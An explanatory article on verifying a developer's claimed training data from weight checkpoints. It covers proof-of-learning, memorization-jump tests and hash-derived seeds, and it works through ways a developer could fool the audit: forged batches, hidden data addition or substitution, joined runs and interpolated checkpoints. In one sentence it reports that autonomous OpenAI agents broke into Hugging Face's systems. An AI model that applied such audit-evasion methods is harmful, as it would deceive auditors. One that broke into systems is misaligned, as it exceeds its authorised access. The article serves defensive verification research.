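# Verifying claimed training data from sequences of weight checkpoints

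## What the developer hands over and what the auditor checks

In training-data verification, an outside auditor checks a developer's account of which data produced a machine-learning model. The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training settings, and a series of copies of the model saved during training. Researchers call a procedure for checking such an account a proof-of-training-data, although the procedures devised so far are statistical tests and spot checks, which fall well short of mathematical proof. One use, which is also a hard case, is checking a developer's claim that it kept hazardous documents, such as instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, out of training.

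### A small training run

Suppose a developer trains a small language model on five million web documents. The model's behavior depends on 100 million adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. Given the beginning of a document, the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how poor those predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in twenty gives about 3.

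Training brings the loss down through a long series of small corrections. The developer takes a batch of 500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, and computes the average loss on it. The developer's software then works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Every weight then moves a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

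The learning rate is a small number that the developer sets. Each update to the weights is a step, and one full pass through the data is an epoch. At 500 documents a step, this run needs 10,000 steps for one epoch. Most optimizers in real use also keep running averages of past gradients, so repeating a step exactly requires the full training state: the weights, those averages, the state of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data.

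The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. Large projects save checkpoints routinely. There are eleven here, W0 to W10, including the random starting weights. The training between one checkpoint and the next is called a segment, and each segment covers 1,000 steps and 500,000 documents. The ordered data, the settings and the checkpoints together make up the training transcript. These proportions are close to those of a real test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, in which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

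The developer also holds back 10,000 documents from the same collection and never trains on them. The auditor uses this validation set to measure the model's loss on comparable text it has not seen. If the documents of segment 7 have a clearly lower loss at W7 than the validation set, the developer probably trained on them. Memorization tests build on that difference. The comparison is valid only if the developer really did hold the validation set back.

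### Why a statement from the developer does not settle the matter

Suppose the developer says that it removed 25,000 documents about dangerous pathogens before training began. It can matter a lot whether that is true. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data used less than 1% of the training computation. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, including adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Removing harmful information after training works less well. In a post on its own filtering experiments, Anthropic notes that it is hard to make a trained model unlearn all of this information without damaging its other abilities. A regulator who relaxes other safeguards because a developer filtered its data is therefore relying on the filtering having happened.

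Outsiders currently get a sentence or two about a model's training data. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety." The company was more specific about an earlier open-weights model and mentioned hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, head of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said that the large companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it."

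The companies may be telling the truth, but outsiders can't distinguish an honest statement from a false one, and a developer that has broken a rule has every reason to make a false one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to other industries' poor record of "checking their own homework." Questioning the finished model is only a partial check, because a developer can hide what the model is able to do.

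A list of the training data is also not enough by itself. The auditor can search it for the pathogen documents, but a developer with something to hide will leave them off, so the audit depends on whether the list is true. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes between checking a record to confirm that training used a given document and checking it to confirm that training did not. A claim that documents were excluded needs the second check, which is harder to do from checkpoints because the auditor has to rule out the use of something the developer never declared.

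### Three false claims

The developer of the small run can falsify its transcript in three basic ways. The examples below all use segment 7, for which the transcript lists 500,000 documents.

The first is data addition, in which the developer trains on all the listed documents and also on the 25,000 pathogen texts, which it leaves off the list. The extra texts add 50 batches, so the segment took 1,050 steps, although the transcript shows 1,000. The auditor cannot measure the model's loss on documents it does not have. If it obtained copies of the removed texts, it could test those, but it would learn nothing about other hazardous material the developer had found elsewhere.

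In data subtraction, the developer trains on only some of the documents it lists, for example 475,000 of 500,000. It might do this to save computation or to take credit for safety-related data that it never used. Subtraction alone puts nothing hazardous into the model, but it matters here because it can hide the addition of other data.

In data substitution, the developer drops 25,000 of the listed documents, trains on the pathogen texts in their place, and reports the original list. The segment still has the right number of documents and steps. Choi and colleagues explain that extra data tends to move the weights further than a normal segment does, which an auditor can look for, but that removing an equal amount of declared data suppresses this extra movement. However, some listed documents were never used, and the auditor can look for that too. The swap affects 5% of one segment and 0.5%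 of the whole run, and it probably reduces the finished model's quality very little.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

The practice of checking a training run from its checkpoints grew out of concern about model theft. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a party to show that it did the work of training a model. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records the training settings and the data used in each batch. To save effort, the verifier checks only the pairs of successive checkpoints with the largest change in weights, where a forger's errors should be easiest to see. For each pair, the verifier repeats the *k* updates from the earlier checkpoint and checks that the result is within a set tolerance of the later one.

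The tolerance is there because the same computation on different hardware gives slightly different numbers. That noise also protects the owner. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) explains that nobody can guess the intermediate weights in advance, so holding them is evidence of having trained the model.

A forgery counts as successful here only if it takes less computation than honest training. The original scheme was vulnerable even by that standard. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts that later researchers built logs that pass the check and take less computation to produce than an honest run.

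Shavit (2023) applied the idea to checking compliance with rules, rather than ownership, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a large language model). A government would check whether a company or another government has kept to agreed limits on training, which could include limits on the data. Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally log snapshots of the weights in their memory and that the developer account for each snapshot with a training transcript.

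Jia and colleagues guarded against an outsider who lacks the true record, whereas Shavit's suspect is the developer who trained the model, knows what went into it, and wants to pass off a different record as the true one. Such a developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the original run cost, so a scheme that only makes forgery as expensive as training is too weak. Shavit named and defined the required procedure, "proof-of-training-transcript," but left open how to build one.

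Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then took up the part of the problem that concerns data. Their definition of a proof-of-training-data covers the way the developer must train, the evidence it must keep, and the test that the auditor applies. It rests on two error rates:

- If the developer reports the dataset it really used, the auditor must accept with probability at least 1 − δ₁. The rate of false accusations is therefore at most δ₁.
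- If the developer reports any other dataset, backed by whatever settings and checkpoints a forger could feasibly compute, the auditor must reject with probability at least 1 − δ₂. The rate of missed lies is therefore at most δ₂.

Both rates have to be far below one half. With δ₂ at 0.1, a developer who hid the pathogen texts would go undetected at most one time in ten. Even an imperfect test may deter lying, under the paper's assumption that a developer will lie only if it expects to escape detection.

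In their July 2023 preprint, Choi and colleagues split the task into two conditions. One is uniqueness, which means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would also lead to the same final weights through a valid series of checkpoints if somebody honestly trained on it. If there is no restriction on how a run may begin, the developer can break uniqueness by declaring that the random starting weights happened to equal W10 and that no training took place. A subtler method is forging, which means searching for harmless documents whose updates nearly match those from the hazardous ones.

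Faithfulness requires that the auditor can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data. All three false claims in the small run violate it, because training from W6 on the listed documents does not produce the real W7. A developer that invents some of the checkpoints also violates it. Uniqueness needs a different defense, because a transcript that exploits a failure of uniqueness has no faulty segment for the auditor to find.

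The version that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published at NeurIPS drops the two conditions and lists attacks instead: non-uniqueness, data subtraction, data addition and "glue-ing," in which the developer presents two successive checkpoints although no training led from one to the other. They explain that the theory of deep learning is too immature to support a guarantee against every possible forger, so they propose particular attacks and show defenses against them. A transcript that passes has been checked only against the listed attacks, which is a weaker result than meeting the definition.

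Practice also falls short of the definition on size. The definition counts any difference between the declared and the true dataset as a lie, but Choi and colleagues concede that an auditor who spends much less than the developer did is nearly certain to miss a difference of a few documents. They therefore aim to catch lies that involve a substantial share of the data. For forbidden material, their goal is a test that confirms that a developer who declared *n* examples of a permitted kind did not also train on *kn* examples of another kind. In the small run, the 25,000 pathogen texts make *k* equal to 0.005. Experiments would have to show whether an audit can detect an addition that small, and whether fewer documents would already be dangerous.

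### The access that an audit assumes

Choi and colleagues assume an auditor who can see the training data, the code and the weights at every checkpoint. The developer trusts this auditor to keep them secret, and the auditor has hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Shavit suggests a way to require less trust. The developer first hands over only hashes, short fingerprints that commit it to the exact contents of its files without revealing them. Later it brings the files to a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and the checks run there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a similar arrangement, a "mutually trusted data center," among the options for states that want to check on each other.

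Auditors do not have such access today. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Cryptographic proofs of training might let the developer disclose less, but *OVIG* (2026) describes them as still too resource-intensive for routine use on large models.

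An auditor with full access could, in principle, repeat the whole training run and compare the result with W10. This would be affordable for the small run. GPT-6 Astra's training text is more than 2,000 times as long, and that comparison leaves out the size of the model. A government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

Besides being expensive, a full re-run may not settle whether the developer is honest. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same instructions drift apart, so even an honest developer's transcript would not lead back to exactly W10, and a mismatch would prove little. Auditors therefore use replay, which means repeating single segments from a saved checkpoint, so that the drift has less time to build up. A close match at the end of a full re-run would not clear the developer either. As Shavit points out, the developer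 may have constructed a second transcript that leads to the same weights from different data, and re-running that transcript would also produce a match.

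## Theory: whether two different datasets can account for the same weights

A developer that trained on pathogen texts could try in two ways to build a second transcript that leads from harmless documents to the same final weights. It could keep its real checkpoints and search for other documents that would account for the change in weights from each checkpoint to the next, which is called forging. Or it could invent a run that has different starting weights and checkpoints but ends with the same final weights. Most work on forging comes from research on deleting personal data from models, and most work on invented runs comes from research on model theft.

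### Two batches with the same gradient

Forging is possible because an update depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Take a model with two weights, both equal to 1, which multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the results. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for one example is

gradient = (prediction − correct answer) × inputs

The table shows two batches of two examples each.

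| Batch | Inputs | Correct answer | Prediction | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | (4, 2) |
| Real | (1, 3) | 2 | 4 | 2 | (2, 6) |
| Forged | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | (6, 0) |
| Forged | (0, 4) | 2 | 4 | 2 | (0, 8) |

Both batches have an average gradient of (3, 4), so with a learning rate of 0.1, both move the weights from (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.6), although they have no example in common. A forger can vary six numbers in each batch, and the update imposes only two constraints on them.

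The real and forged batches have the same average gradient only at the weights (1, 1). One step later, at (0.7, 0.6), the average is (1.25, 1.25) for the real batch and (1.65, 0.8) for the forged one. A forger therefore has to know the weights at a given step before choosing the examples for it, as a developer with its own checkpoints does.

A batch of one example can be forged in far fewer ways. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that in this kind of model the forged inputs must be a multiple of the real ones. For instance, inputs of (4, 2) with a correct answer of 5 have the same gradient as the first example in the table. If the model also has a bias, a constant added to every prediction, even these forgeries fail, because the gradient for the bias is the error, which differs between the forged and real examples. The two batches in the table would still match,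 since their average errors are equal.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, prove similar results for fully connected neural networks that sort inputs into classes. Two different single examples never have the same gradient. For larger batches, infinitely many exact forgeries exist whenever

d × b > h × (d + b)

where *d* is the number of input values, *b* the batch size and *h* the number of units in the first hidden layer. The forger changes the inputs in directions that the first layer ignores, and chooses the changes so that their effects on the gradient cancel out. Suliman and colleagues did this for 32 images of handwritten digits and a network with eight hidden units. Each image has 784 pixels, so the two sides of the inequality are 25,088 and 6,528. The forged batch matched the real gradient to within about 10⁻⁷.

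This result is limited because the inequality can hold only if the first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the batch. The forged inputs may also not be valid images, because pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the method can produce any real number. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find exact forgeries that are also valid images, and they conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible. Text is also made of discrete units, so someone forging documents would probably face the same obstacle.

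### Whether approximate forgeries pass

An exact match may be unnecessary, since auditors have to tolerate some hardware noise. Thudi and colleagues (2022) used this to argue that a training record cannot by itself show that a model never learned from a given example. As Suliman and colleagues describe the method, the forger removes the unwanted examples from the dataset, draws many candidate batches from the rest, and keeps the one whose update lands closest to the recorded weights. Kong and colleagues (2022) made the search more efficient and pointed out that a developer accused of training on someone's data could refute the accusation with a forged record that omits that data.

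Thudi and colleagues also proved that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that a forgery exists approaches 1 as the batch size grows, because averages over very large batches hardly depend on which examples are in them. But the proof assumes the real and forged examples come from the same distribution. Pathogen manuals and ordinary web pages do not, so the theorem does not directly cover a dishonest developer who trains on the manuals and claims to have used web pages.

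Suliman and colleagues tested whether forged updates come close enough to fool an auditor who sets the tolerance carefully. They trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and recorded the weights after every step. They then recomputed the steps ten times to measure the honest errors, which arise because a graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order each time, changing the rounding. They also ran the published forging attacks on these training records. The table gives the errors for three number formats, including the two 16-bit formats that developers use to speed up training.

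| Number format | Largest honest error | Error when the forger replaces the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times the honest error |
| float16 | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times the honest error |
| bfloat16 | about 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times the honest error |

An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of honest error would catch all of these whole-batch forgeries. Replacing a single example is easier, because the rest of the batch dilutes the difference. The forging error then ranged from about ten times the honest error to nearly 100,000 times, but with bfloat16 and batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the honest error. Examples on which the model already had a low loss were the easiest to replace, since they contributed little to the gradient.

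In the small run, a developer that spread 25,000 pathogen texts evenly over segment 7 would have to replace 25 of the 500 documents in every batch. This share lies between the two cases in the experiment, and Suliman and colleagues found that the error rises quickly as the share increases. Current forging methods would probably fail in this run if the auditor could check every step.

The auditor of the small run cannot do that, because the developer saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. Honest errors build up over a segment, so the tolerance must be wider. The forger also has more freedom, because it needs to match only the total movement over 1,000 updates. The experiments tested only single steps, so this case remains open.

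Even for single steps, the right tolerance is hard to find. Baluta and colleagues (2023) argued for a tolerance of zero because the same software, hardware and random seeds should always give the same result. Suliman and colleagues measured zero error when they turned off the chip's automatic tuning and recomputed on the same type of chip. When they used a different type, the error was about 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who demanded an exact match would have accused an honest developer.

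### How rare forgeries are

Dixit and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask what share of all possible examples would work as forgeries. For linear regression, the kind of model in the worked example, they consider a region of radius *R* in a space of *d* input values. The share of that region whose gradient comes within ε of the target is at most

d / (d − 1) × ε / R²

With ten input values, a tolerance ε of 0.01 and a radius of 10, at most about one point in 9,000 qualifies. For a broader class of models, the volume of the forging set provably shrinks at least as fast as ε to the power (*d* − *r*)/2, where *r* is the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If *d* is 102 and *r* is 2, halving the tolerance divides the bound by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

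These figures apply to someone who picks examples at random. A forger would instead solve for them, as in the worked example, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible. They argue that the resulting examples would look so unnatural that an auditor could detect them with statistical tests, which is plausible but has not been shown for text. The general bound also contains a constant that grows rapidly with *d*. At a fixed tolerance, the bound eventually becomes too large to rule anything out, so the tolerance has to shrink as the data gets more complex.

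These bounds also apply to a single step. They concern which examples, or which replacements within one batch, would produce nearly the same update from the weights at that step. For a fixed number of replaced examples, the batch bound loosens as the batch grows. Dixit and colleagues do not bound the number of ways to forge a whole segment between two distant checkpoints, or to reach the final weights through different intermediate weights.

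### Inventing a run that ends at known weights

In attacks on proof-of-learning, the attacker has stolen a finished model and wants to produce a training record for it with less computation than the training took. The attacker can choose the starting weights, the data or the order of the data.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reviews the attacks that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. In one, the attacker constructs training examples whose update changes the weights directly to those of the stolen model. Neither team got this attack to work. Fang and colleagues point out that a small color image has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, while an update to the network has 270,000 values. Adjusting the image can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

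Zhang and colleagues had more success with an attack in which the attacker picks starting weights close to the stolen ones, fills the gap with evenly spaced checkpoints, and alters the data so that the gradient is nearly zero. When the auditor replays a step, the weights hardly move, and the next invented checkpoint is close enough to match within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues note that testing whether the starting weights look random does not prevent this attack, because such tests are too loose.

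Fang and colleagues found that the attack stops working if the auditor compares checkpoints at shorter intervals with a tighter tolerance. They then showed that an attacker could get the same effect more simply by declaring a tiny learning rate and using random data. Their second attack works against an auditor who checks only the five largest updates in each epoch. The attacker carries out five large, genuine updates and invents the rest.

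Both attacks depend on how the auditor checks the record. Fang and colleagues propose scaling the tolerance to the size of the update and report that this stopped every attack then known. Choi and colleagues likewise divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved, so a step that doesn't move the weights no longer passes.

Fang and colleagues had little success reaching the stolen weights through genuine training. They gave a model new starting weights and tried an update on each training example separately. None of the updates brought the model closer to the target, and the result was the same after 200 epochs of training. If every example moves the model away from the target, reordering the data is unlikely to help. When they manufactured data instead, lowering the ordinary training loss tended to increase the distance from the target, and vice versa.

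They nevertheless conclude that nobody can currently prove that a proof-of-learning check is robust. A proof would need an accurate model of hardware noise and an answer to whether knowing a network's final weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid path to them. Both are open problems. The failed attacks are also weaker evidence in a data audit, because the attacker in these experiments had the finished model and the training data, while a dishonest developer also has the starting weights, the later checkpoints and the order of the data.

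### A seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues respond by taking the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. Before training, the developer follows a fixed procedure:

1. It puts the dataset in some initial order and computes a hash of every document.
2. It joins these hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed.
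3. It feeds the seed into two public pseudorandom generators. One produces the starting weights and the other the order of the documents.
4. It holds back the last documents in that order as the validation set and trains on the others in sequence.

As a formula, with *H* for the hash function and ∘ for joining strings end to end, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

where d₁ to dₐ are the documents and s_rand is the number that the developer chooses, which allows it to run several experiments on the same data. The auditor needs only the hashes to recompute the seed. It then checks that W0 is what the generator produces and, with a statistical test on the later checkpoints, that the developer really used the documents in the prescribed order.

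Suppose the developer of the small run included the 25,000 pathogen texts in its dataset and later wants to replace them in the record with harmless pages. Changing even one bit of one document changes the seed, which produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. The recomputed W0 then doesn't match the real one, so the auditor can reject the transcript before testing any segment.

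The same procedure blocks forging. To forge a batch, the developer has to know the weights at the step where the batch will go. But putting the forged documents into the dataset changes the order, so they land elsewhere and no longer match the weights. The developer could try other values of s_rand, but that allows only about 4.3 billion attempts per dataset, which is negligible compared with the number of possible orders of five million documents. Choi and colleagues mention that data producing the desired gradient at almost any weights the run might pass through could theoretically get around this, but they know of no method for making such data.

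The cryptographic part of the argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function whose outputs are completely unpredictable. No real hash function fully meets that description, and Choi and colleagues leave choosing a suitable replacement to later work.

### Why a second honest run should not reach the same weights

The developer could also assemble a harmless dataset, compute its seed properly, train on it honestly, and hope to arrive at the weights of the hazardous model. The seed does not by itself rule this out. If most runs ended with nearly the same weights, a few attempts might be enough.

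Choi and colleagues give an informal argument that this would take an impossible number of attempts. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different list of weights, but the network still computes the same function. A layer of 100 units has 100! such arrangements, or roughly 10¹⁵⁸.

Ordinary training preserves these rearrangements. If *P* stands for one of them, then on the same data

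train(P(W0)) = P(train(W0))

so a run that starts from rearranged weights ends at the correspondingly rearranged result. The usual random starting distributions make every arrangement of the starting weights equally likely, and every arrangement of the final weights is therefore equally likely too. Now suppose that *k* of these endings are all more than 2r apart. At most one can lie within a distance *r* of the target, because two that did would be no more than 2r from each other. The chance of landing near the target is then at most about one in *k*. If *k* grows faster than any polynomial in the number of weights, no feasible number of attempts will do.

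Fang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained copies of an image network that differed only in their starting weights and data sampling. The weights of the finished copies were 71.5 apart on average, while the weights of a single copy had a length of only about 55.5.

The argument depends on the final weights being far apart, and Choi and colleagues describe cases where they are not. A linear model has no hidden units to rearrange, and its loss typically has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any start. A developer could therefore alter the dataset slightly, use the new seed honestly, and still finish at almost the same weights. A network can also have a degenerate solution. For example, if the correct answer is 0 for every input, training may drive all the weights to zero, and rearranging zeros changes nothing. Choi and colleagues leave open which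 conditions exclude such cases in general, although an auditor could rearrange a particular model's final weights and measure how far they move.

To compute the seed, the developer must also have the data before training on it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, so much of the data does not exist at the start and the developer cannot hash it. The same problem arises when several models train together and generate data for one another. If the data arrives in installments, the developer can compute a new seed for each one, as long as each is too large for the developer to find a favorable order by trial and error. For a language model that goes through reinforcement learning after its main training, the method could cover the main training but would leave the later stage open to forging.

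### Interleaving undeclared data

Even where the seed works as intended, it covers only the documents the developer hashes. The developer of the small run can leave the pathogen texts out of the declared dataset and compute the seed from the harmless documents alone. It then starts from the correct W0 and trains on the declared documents in the correct order, but during segment 7 it adds 50 extra batches of pathogen texts or puts a few of these texts into each existing batch.

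The auditor's recomputed seed and the starting weights both match. The declared documents also appear in the correct segments, so the test of data order shows no discrepancy. Choi and colleagues class this as data addition. To detect it, the auditor has to replay segment 7 and find that the resulting weights differ from the reported checkpoint by more than hardware noise.

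## Experiments that test whether declared data was used

Replay takes too much compute for an auditor to use on more than a few segments, so a developer that falsifies a modest number has a good chance of escaping detection. Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. They found that right after a language model trains on a document, it predicts that document slightly better than comparable documents it has not seen. This advantage should be missing if the developer skipped the document or invented the checkpoint.

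### The memorization score and the memorization jump

The memorization score of an example *d* at a checkpoint *W* is

M(d, W) = average validation loss at W − loss on d at W

A positive score means that the model predicts the example better than it predicts the average validation document. That alone proves little, because some text, such as a standard software license, is easy to predict whether or not the model has trained on it. The memorization jump removes much of this difference by comparing the example with itself one checkpoint earlier:

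jump(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a document in segment 7 of the small run has a loss of 3.10 at W6 and 2.90 at W7, while the average validation loss falls from 3.05 to 3.00. The document's score rises from −0.05 to 0.10, so its jump is 0.15. The document's loss fell by 0.20, but 0.05 of that is general improvement, which the validation documents share.

Choi and colleagues plot the average scores on a grid with a row for each segment's data and a column for each checkpoint. The table uses invented numbers to show the pattern for an honest run.

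| Data from | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Segment 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Segment 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Segment 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Scores are near zero before the model reaches a segment, peak at the checkpoint that ends it, and then fade. The peaks form a diagonal line across the grid.

### The training runs

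The main experiments used the GPT-2 run with 124 million weights and 18 segments. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak by the end. Choi and colleagues also tested three models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, from Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released with their checkpoints and the exact order of their training data. Each of the three has 144 checkpoints, from which they chose blocks near the start, middle and end of training.

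In the GPT-2 run, the average score of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint that ended the segment. When Choi and colleagues drew the grid with a random data order instead of the real one, this diagonal pattern disappeared, so it depends on when the model saw each document. In a separate run that went through the same data twice, the diagonal appeared in both epochs.

At the checkpoint that ended a segment, most of the segment's examples had a jump above the median, so the high average did not come from a few unusual documents. An auditor can therefore work with a random sample. Choi and colleagues used 1% of each segment for most of their tests, or about 4.9 million tokens per segment in the GPT-2 run, and the pattern was sometimes still visible with 0.1%.

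### Testing the order of the data

The defense against forging requires the developer to use a data order derived from a hash of the dataset. The auditor can check for each checkpoint Wᵢ whether the developer followed that order:

1. Compute the jumps at Wᵢ for a random sample of examples from the whole training set, and find their median.
2. Draw *n* examples from segment *i* and count how many have a jump above that median. Call this count *t*.
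3. Compute the probability of getting at least *t* heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin.

If the documents of segment *i* had no special connection to Wᵢ, each would have an even chance of landing above the median. If 65 out of 100 land above it, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.0018, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the model trained on these documents just before Wᵢ. Pooling the counts from all the segments makes a weaker effect detectable. With 100 examples from each of 18 segments and only 55% above the median, the probability is about 1 in 80,000.

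The test shows which segment a document belongs to, but not its position within the segment. Choi and colleagues therefore require at least two checkpoints per epoch, because every order of the data would look the same with only one.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because the developer may have lied or the model may have memorized too little for the sample to show it. Choi and colleagues have the auditor repeat the test with a larger sample and, if it fails again, replay the segment or reject the transcript. A developer can pass the test after training on only part of the declared data. If 90% of an honest segment's examples would land above the median, a developer who skipped half of them would still get about 70% and pass easily.

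### An upper bound on skipped data

To estimate how much of a segment the developer could have skipped, the auditor looks at the examples with the smallest jumps. The auditor finds the threshold below which a chosen share of the validation documents fall, such as 10%. Few documents that the model trained on should fall below this threshold, because training raised their scores. Skipped documents should behave like validation documents, so about 10% of them should fall below it.

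If κ is the share of the segment that the developer skipped, then

segment share below = κ × validation share below + (1 − κ) × honest share below

where the honest share is the percentage that would fall below the threshold if the developer had skipped nothing. The auditor doesn't know the honest share, but it cannot be negative. Dropping that term gives

κ ≤ segment share below ÷ validation share below

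Suppose 5.25% of the segment's examples fall below the threshold, compared with 10% of the validation set. The bound is 5.25 ÷ 10, so the developer skipped at most about 52.5% of the segment. A true subtraction of 50% produces this result if the honest share is 0.5%, because the skipped half contributes 0.5 × 10% = 5% and the other half contributes 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.25%. The next table repeats the calculation for the levels of subtraction that Choi and colleagues tested, assuming the same honest share.

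| Share really skipped | Segment examples below the threshold | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.975% | 9.75% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 52.5% |
| 95% | 9.525% | 95.25% |

A high bound marks the segment as one to replay, but it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything. The bound can also be too low, and in Choi and colleagues' own experiments it was sometimes lower than the true share. The published version of the paper derives the bound by assuming that the developer skipped a random selection of documents and that the subtraction did not move the validation threshold. Choi and colleagues show that the second assumption is not essential, because the honest term cannot be negative either way. But the share of skipped documents below the threshold may not be exactly 10%, and when the honest share is close to zero, nothing offsets a shortfall.

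A dishonest developer could violate the first assumption by skipping documents that closely resemble others it kept, so that their loss would fall anyway. Fewer than 10% of the skipped documents would then land below the threshold, and the auditor would underestimate how much data was subtracted. The developer could also bias the test by choosing validation documents with unusually small jumps, but not if the hash-derived order determines which documents to hold back.

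### What the bound could detect in the small run

In the small run, the developer who swapped in 25,000 pathogen texts skipped 5% of the documents it declared for segment 7. An auditor who samples 1% of the segment examines 5,000 documents. If 0.5% of the documents in an honest segment fall below the threshold, an honest sample would contain about 25 of them, give or take 5 by chance. The sample from the falsified segment would contain about 49. The auditor would probably notice the difference if they knew the normal count from other segments.

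If the model memorizes less, the same falsification is much harder to detect. With an honest share of 3%, the expected counts are 150 for an honest segment and about 168 for the falsified one, and chance alone moves the count by about 12.

The developer could also spread the swap over the whole run, skipping 0.5% of every segment. Even with an honest share of 0.5%, a sample of 50,000 documents from all ten segments would then contain about 274 below the threshold instead of 250, with a chance variation of about 16. A larger sample would reduce the chance variation, but without an untouched segment for comparison, the auditor would have to replay some training to learn the normal count. These calculations favor the auditor because they assume random skipping and ignore error in the threshold.

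### The cost of the tests

Choi and colleagues put the cost of these tests at 1.3% of the computation used in training. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *s* the cost of training on one of them. Computing only the loss on an example costs about *s*/3, because the auditor can leave out the gradient. With a 1% sample, the auditor computes four sets of losses for each segment:

- two for the segment's own examples, at the checkpoints before and after it
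- one for validation examples, whose losses at the earlier checkpoint are already known from the previous segment
- one for randomly chosen training examples, for the order test

The total is

4 × 0.01 × n × s/3 ≈ 0.013 × n × s

Training took n × s compute, so the memorization tests add about 1.3%. This figure excludes hashing the dataset and replaying suspicious segments. Replaying one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add another 5.6%, more than four times as much as all the memorization tests.

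### Joined runs and invented checkpoints

A developer can hide training on undeclared data by presenting the early checkpoints of a harmless run, followed by the later checkpoints of a different run that began with that data. The final weights and most of the training shown are real. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint.

The distance between the weights jumped sharply at the join, which would lead an auditor to replay that segment. The grid of scores also changed. In the honest example above, joining two runs after W2 would leave the diagonal intact, because each later checkpoint followed training on its own segment. But the scores of segments 1 and 2 would drop to about zero at W3 and W4, since the second model never saw those documents. In the GPT-2 experiment, memory of earlier segments ended just as abruptly. Detecting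 this drop depends on traces that last beyond one segment, which are weaker than the peak. The drop would also be missing if the second run had trained on the declared early documents as well as the hidden ones, which would be a case of data addition.

To avoid the large jump in the weights, the developer can invent intermediate checkpoints by mixing the weights on either side:

invented checkpoint = a × later weights + (1 − a) × earlier weights

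with *a* rising in small steps from 0 to 1. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest this way. By choosing the values of *a* carefully, they made the validation loss follow the curve of an honest run exactly, so an auditor who looked only at that curve would have noticed nothing. The grid exposed the invented checkpoints even with a 1% sample, because the diagonal was missing. No training on segment 8, for example, had taken place just before the supposed W8. An experiment with the Pythia model of 1 billion weights, in which they replaced the checkpoints between the 67th and the 80th, gave the same result.

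The developer could restore the diagonal by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the documents declared for it. Choi and colleagues expect this training to move the weights enough to show in the distances between checkpoints, but they did not test this.

### Skipped data

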